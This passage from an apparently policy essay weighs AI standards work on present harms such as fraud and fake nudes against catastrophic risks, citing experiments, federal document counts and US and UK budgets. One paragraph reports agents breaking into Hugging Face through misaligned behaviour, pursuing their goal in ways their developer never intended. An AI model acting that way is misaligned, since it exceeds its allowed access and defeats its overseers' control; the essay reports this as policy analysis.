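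Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh provide some support for this. They assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had set up institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking whether developers keep their commitments. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A shortage of incident reports also makes fraud harder to study. The assessment covers what countries have in place rather than how well it works.

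The reply is that agencies responsible for fraud and image abuse rarely have technical tests of their own. The FTC can punish a website for ignoring a request to remove an image, but to decide whether a chatbot's safeguards are reasonable, it needs an agreed way to measure how often the chatbot will generate fake nude images of real people. Banks can delay payments without NIST's help, but they can't easily tell which deepfake detector works. ETSI published its pass/fail scenarios for deepfakes only in October 2026, years after deepfake tools became popular.

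Outside experts can also fill gaps that a standards body leaves. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risk, so they drafted some themselves. Fraud specialists could do the same now. NIST would still have to review and publish the text, but that takes far less work than writing it from scratch.

Probably the best argument for giving present harms less weight than catastrophic risks is that people with security clearances and a background in virology are scarce, and it would be wasteful to have them test face-swap apps. But this doesn't justify doing nothing about fraud. Testing whether a model refuses to write scam messages doesn't require a classified laboratory, and police and consumer agencies could use the results immediately.

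### Fairness

AI-made sexual imagery overwhelmingly shows women and girls, and Americans aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 figures. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that critics of AI safety call it "deferred justice" when society postpones fixing such inequalities until it has dealt with speculative future risks. Nobody can reduce those risks to zero, so people suffering now could wait indefinitely.

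Oduro (2025), of the research institute Data & Society, argues in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the choice of which harms to study reflects who has power. She says governments increasingly study harms that threaten the state. Some harms to individuals, such as child abuse images, still receive attention, but discrimination does not. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, she asked for every proposed working group to include civil society's concerns. Instead, the one group on society and technology became a group on safety and security.

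Barrett and colleagues reply that catastrophes often fall hardest on disadvantaged people, so preventing them is also a matter of fairness. That is plausible, since people with cramped homes and no savings have fewer ways to protect themselves in a pandemic. Present harms, by contrast, don't always fall on the poorest. The average loss in AI-related investment fraud was about $145,000, which people can lose only if they have that much or can borrow it.

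The reply weakens the claim that fairness always favours present harms, because a person who would die in 2035 has as much claim to protection as someone defrauded today. But it doesn't address the complaint about indefinite delay. A body that cares about fairness can act on that complaint without deciding whose suffering matters most. It should guarantee some work on known harms each year and make sure that victims' groups can afford to take part in its committees.

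### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose a standards body can afford to build ten new tests. It could follow one of four policies.

| Policy | How it would choose the ten tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Five for present harms and five for catastrophic risks | Ignores differences in cost and in how much each test would help |
| Present harms first | Fraud, sexual imagery and ordinary cybercrime until those tests are adequate | Leaves the body unprepared for a new kind of disaster |
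| Catastrophe first | Weapons, loss of control and major cyberattacks until those tests are adequate | May never reach nudify tools |
| Separate tracks | Different tools and staff for each, with no fixed ratio | Can miss harms that belong to both |

Hardly anyone asks for exactly equal weight. Barrett and colleagues come closest in their 2025 profile for developers of large models. They ask developers to identify foreseeable misuse, and list both illegal content and help with weapons as examples. A developer therefore has to consider both, but doesn't have to spend the same amount on each. Running the same number of tests for each wouldn't make spending equal either, since a test of scam messages might take a few weeks while a weapons test might need a secure laboratory.

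In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues for putting present harms first. He divides risks into observable ones, which need governing immediately, and speculative ones, such as a superintelligence with harmful goals. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, as saying in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. Oduro, more mildly, objects to governments abandoning well-documented harms but doesn't propose that they stop studying catastrophes.

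Events have since weakened El Louadi's argument that nobody could design governance for such a threat before it existed. Within eight months of his writing, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which it later blamed on misaligned behaviour, meaning that its agents had pursued their goal in ways OpenAI never intended. Those agents were not superintelligent, but standards for containing agents are now plainly possible. His list of observable risks is also limited to lost jobs, bias and concentrated power, so a standards body that followed it could still neglect fraud and fake nudes.

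When Britain's AI Security Institute changed its name in 2025, its language put catastrophic risks first. Oduro quotes its promise to study "the most serious risks posed by the technology". In practice its priorities are mixed, because its remit also covers fraud and child abuse imagery. The EU's 2025 code of practice puts catastrophic risks first more consistently. It requires signatories to assess the four risks it names but lets them decide whether to include intimate imagery. That is reasonable for a document about the most advanced models, but it would be a poor rule for a standards body with a wider scope.

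In their November 2026 report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend separate tracks for different kinds of harm. They call for rapid response and containment where harms are frequent and spread fast, and long-term monitoring where effects build up slowly. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance, and keep the ability to shut a system down. These tools match the harms fairly well. Quick removal helps someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, but it would be useless against a pathogen.

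The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee took a similar approach in its May 2025 background paper. It asked how legislators should weigh common, concrete harms against remote ones that might be catastrophic, then described different measures for each. This separation only helps if each harm is matched with the right measures. But the common harms in the paper came from automated decisions in areas such as hiring and healthcare. The committee grouped deepfake pornography and cloned-voice scams with the risks of the most advanced models, although many nudify tools run on far simpler ones.

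Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups which divide the work neatly may never examine how the parts fit together. Both groups can then miss problems that concern them both. For example, fraud by AI agents may seem too ordinary for a team that studies catastrophes and too technically advanced for one that studies fake images. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields work together on shared problems, including by designing tests and standards, though they don't claim that this suits every dispute.

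The arguments favor separate tracks with some shared tests over the other three policies. A body can adopt this policy without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe or deciding how many frauds are as bad as one death. It still has to divide its budget between the tracks, and each track needs staff to achieve much.

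## Does attention to one kind of risk take it from the other?

There is no good evidence that attention to catastrophic risk has reduced attention to present harms, but researchers have properly tested only one version of the claim. In experiments, headlines about AI threatening humanity did not reliably make people less worried about its current harms. US federal documents seem to mention fraud at least as often as dangerous capabilities. New money for AI safety in the United States and Britain is going mainly to work on cyber and biological threats, but the budgets don't show that it would otherwise have gone to work on fraud or fake nudes.

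### What headlines do to public concern

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this advice, notes that the Washington Post ran a similarly dismissive piece a week later. The complaint can mean that talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms, that it changes what officials write about, or that it diverts money and staff. Any of these could be true without the others.

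Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes the public less concerned about immediate ones. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British. Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

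Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower any rating of immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The published figures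 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so this experiment makes a fall of 0.42 very unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the claim. But participants could rate both deepfakes and extinction highly, while a minister with limited time has to choose between them. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants were paid volunteers rather than officials. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the opposing view that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

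No later experiment seems to have repeated the test. The closest is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study of campaign messages with 1,063 respondents. It reports that concern about AI rises when messages are about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not kept people engaged. These findings suggest that people who campaign on catastrophic risk have a practical reason to talk about present harms too, but they don't show whether messages about extinction reduce concern about anything else.

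### What US federal documents mention

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents on AI, including proposed and enacted laws, executive orders and agency papers. All had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each document for the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about. It judged whether the document mentioned each risk and whether it described measures against that risk in detail, which usually took at least a paragraph.

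| Risk, by its title in the study | Documents mentioning it | Share of all 684 | Documents covering it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
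| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |

These figures put fraud ahead of both dangerous capabilities and weapons, but the fraud count may be mislabeled. An appendix to the study prints the definition of cyberattacks and weapons under the title for fraud, and vice versa. If this is only a printing mistake, the table is right. If the model used the swapped definitions, 160 documents mention cyberattacks and weapons and 112 mention fraud. There is some reason to suspect the second, because only 20% of the 160 documents also mention the finance sector, which seems low for documents about fraud.

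Either way, at least 112 documents mention fraud, close to the 123 that mention dangerous capabilities. Neither subject has crowded out the other.

The study can't show the same for sexual imagery, because it has no separate category for such images. Like the expert survey, it counts sexual images of real people as fraud and child abuse material as toxic content. A document that mentions only phishing therefore counts the same as one that mentions only fake nudes.

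The figures also combine all the years, so they can't show whether attention shifted from one kind of risk to the other. Counting the documents year by year would show whether mentions of fraud fell as mentions of dangerous capabilities rose. Every document counts equally, whether it is a failed bill or a major executive order, and general fraud laws that never mention AI aren't counted. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which supplied the classifications, describes its patterns as indicative because a systematic check of the model's output is still under way.

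The largest gaps between expert concern and official attention occur among both present and future risks. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts which three risks worried them most, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. Just 21 federal documents mention it, and one covers it in detail. Environmental damage is already happening, yet only 38 documents mention it. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials avoid subjects that are technically hard to monitor or on which the people affected can't easily agree. If so, fraud may get official attention more easily than many other harms, because hardly anyone defends it.

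### Where the money goes

NIST's AI budget for the 2026 financial year was $56 million, with 93 positions. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for $73 million and 127 positions. The whole increase beyond inflation, about $16 million, would go to NIST's testing centre, now called CAISSI, raising its budget from $11 million to $27 million. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of models' capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security, and the other $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models.

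The request lists cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models as subjects for this work. It doesn't mention fraud or sexual imagery. Only two of the 34 new positions have titles that name a type of harm, and both are for specialists in offensive hacking. Another 14 are for research and evaluation scientists or engineers, who could in principle test anything.

The money for this apparent shift towards catastrophic risk would not come from NIST's other AI work, which would keep its remaining $46 million or so. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the cuts falling elsewhere, with funding for NIST's laboratory programmes dropping from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Basic measurement science would lose the most, about $53 million. The request would pay for more testing of biological threats but cut NIST's wider work on biotechnology by $20 million, or a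 third. Cybersecurity and privacy would lose $4.5 million, or 5%. That programme probably pays for some of NIST's work on phishing and identity checks, so work on present-day harms might lose a little funding.

Congress doesn't have to follow the request. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. With a budget that small, the centre can't have taken much money from anything else. The article also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

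Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025–26 and planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029–30 to maintain its existing work (DSIT, 2025). The budget plan lists this funding on one line and doesn't divide it between work on crime, weapons and loss of control.

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports a further £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures and £130 million for cyber defence. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the biosecurity work. None of these items is specifically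 for work on fraud or sexual imagery, although the institute's criminal misuse team could receive part of the £120 million.

Priorities have clearly moved towards biological and cyber threats, but that doesn't mean work on present harms lost money. The cyber funding should help victims of ordinary ransomware, and the police and the Home Office have their own budgets for fraud and abuse imagery. To show a loss, we would need to know how many people worked on each harm before and after the change, and what the government would have bought instead, but neither country's budget documents include this information.

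Groups with different priorities have also asked together for a larger budget. In May 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) sent the US Senate a letter asking for $47.7 million more for NIST's work on AI. The signers included the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had warned NIST a year earlier against neglecting current harms. The letter noted that Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised another letter in April 2026, and its signers included Public Knowledge, a consumer group, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. These groups evidently expected to gain more from a bigger budget than from competing for shares of a small one. Neither letter proposes how to split the money between present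 and future harms, so the groups could disagree about that again if NIST receives it.

### Why rules for the strongest models miss many nudify apps

Testing only the strongest models does little to reduce present harms, even with a generous budget. An old image generator or a cheap app is enough to make a fake nude. Someone trying to make a new pathogen would gain most from a model that can reason about biology at an expert level, and only a few companies build those. A rule that applies to those companies can address much of the danger from weapons while not covering most nudify sites. The EU's code for general-purpose models and NIST's draft misuse guidance both have this weakness because their thresholds exclude small models.

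An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues more broadly against relying on interventions in models. It distinguishes a hazard, the possibility of future harm, from harm that has occurred, and argues that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce harm. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, when the levees around New Orleans failed and were followed by a new flood-control system that cost $14.5 billion. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which better levees don't fix, also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

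The comparison works well for fake nudes, which depend on app stores, payment companies and platforms as well as on the model. It works less well for pathogens, where the model may be one of the few points at which anyone can intervene before the harm is done.

The mismatch is only partial. Grok, a leading company's product, produced fake sexual images on a scale that few nudify sites could match. A rule for leading developers would have covered Grok if the rule had named that harm and set a threshold that image tools could meet. Fraud is a mixed case, because an old model can write a convincing scam email but fraud by AI agents takes a more capable one.

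Cybercrime is the main exception. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Eastern Eye reported no successful attacks at the time. The flaws could expose a small shop to extortion and a hospital to sabotage, and the same fix would protect both.

### Can small harms build up to a catastrophe?

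If present harms can lead to a catastrophe, work on them is also work on catastrophic risk. In her 2025 article *Two types of AI existential risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions reinforce each other and weaken a society's economy, politics and infrastructure, until a shock the society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Hoes and Gilardi cite her article for the point that immediate and existential risks need not exclude each other.

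If fraud with cloned voices becomes so common, for example, that people stop trusting and answering calls from their bank, their hospital or the police, officials might be unable to reach them during an epidemic or a large cyberattack. Each fraud is small, but the loss of trust would then make a manageable emergency much worse.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways in which existing and near-future AI could make other known existential dangers more likely without directly causing them. It is a position paper, so it describes plausible routes but does not estimate how likely they are. It also notes that AI might help people deal with existential risks.

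The main objection to the accumulative account is that societies absorb a great deal of harm without collapsing. Banks change their checks, people become more careful, and police shut down some of the gangs. Even the Consumer Federation of America's high estimate for all US internet crime, $148.2 billion a year, is only about 0.5% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy. The financial losses alone are far too small to cause a collapse, so fraud would have to do it through lost trust or broken infrastructure. Without a way to tell when harms are reinforcing each other, almost any problem could count as a step towards extinction, and the account would not help a standards body choose between problems.

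The account would also give some present harms priority over others, which many advocates for victims would dislike. Ransomware in hospitals and failed identity checks would rank high because they weaken systems that everyone uses. A fake nude circulating in one school would rank low. It is devastating for the girl in it but hardly affects a country's ability to survive a crisis, unless such abuse drives large numbers of women out of public life. Her claim to protection shouldn't depend on whether the abuse has that wider effect.

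### The case for joint work

In a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it was a mistake to divide AI's impacts into near-term and long-term concerns, with a separate camp for each. Research on making current systems reliable and understandable may help with later ones, and the institutions and habits that governments establish now will shape what they can do about more powerful systems. Their argument requires only that a government that learns to test models and act on the results for one purpose will be better prepared to do so for another, not that fraud will cause a catastrophe.

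Incident reporting for present-day harms can also help regulators prepare for long-term risks. A regulator that already receives prompt reports of deepfake fraud has staff who know whom to call, companies that are used to answering, and legal powers it has already used. It would still need new specialists to deal with a model with dangerous biological capabilities, but it would not have to build everything during an emergency.

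Joint work on both kinds of risk can hide a choice about priorities. If ten people work on "AI misuse", their manager decides whether the next test is for scam messages or pathogens, and outsiders may find that decision harder to see than a budget with two separate lines. The side with more political support can gradually take over. The US AI Safety Institute covered fake sexual images and biological weapons in the same draft guidance in January 2025, but within a year and a half its successor was concentrating on national security.
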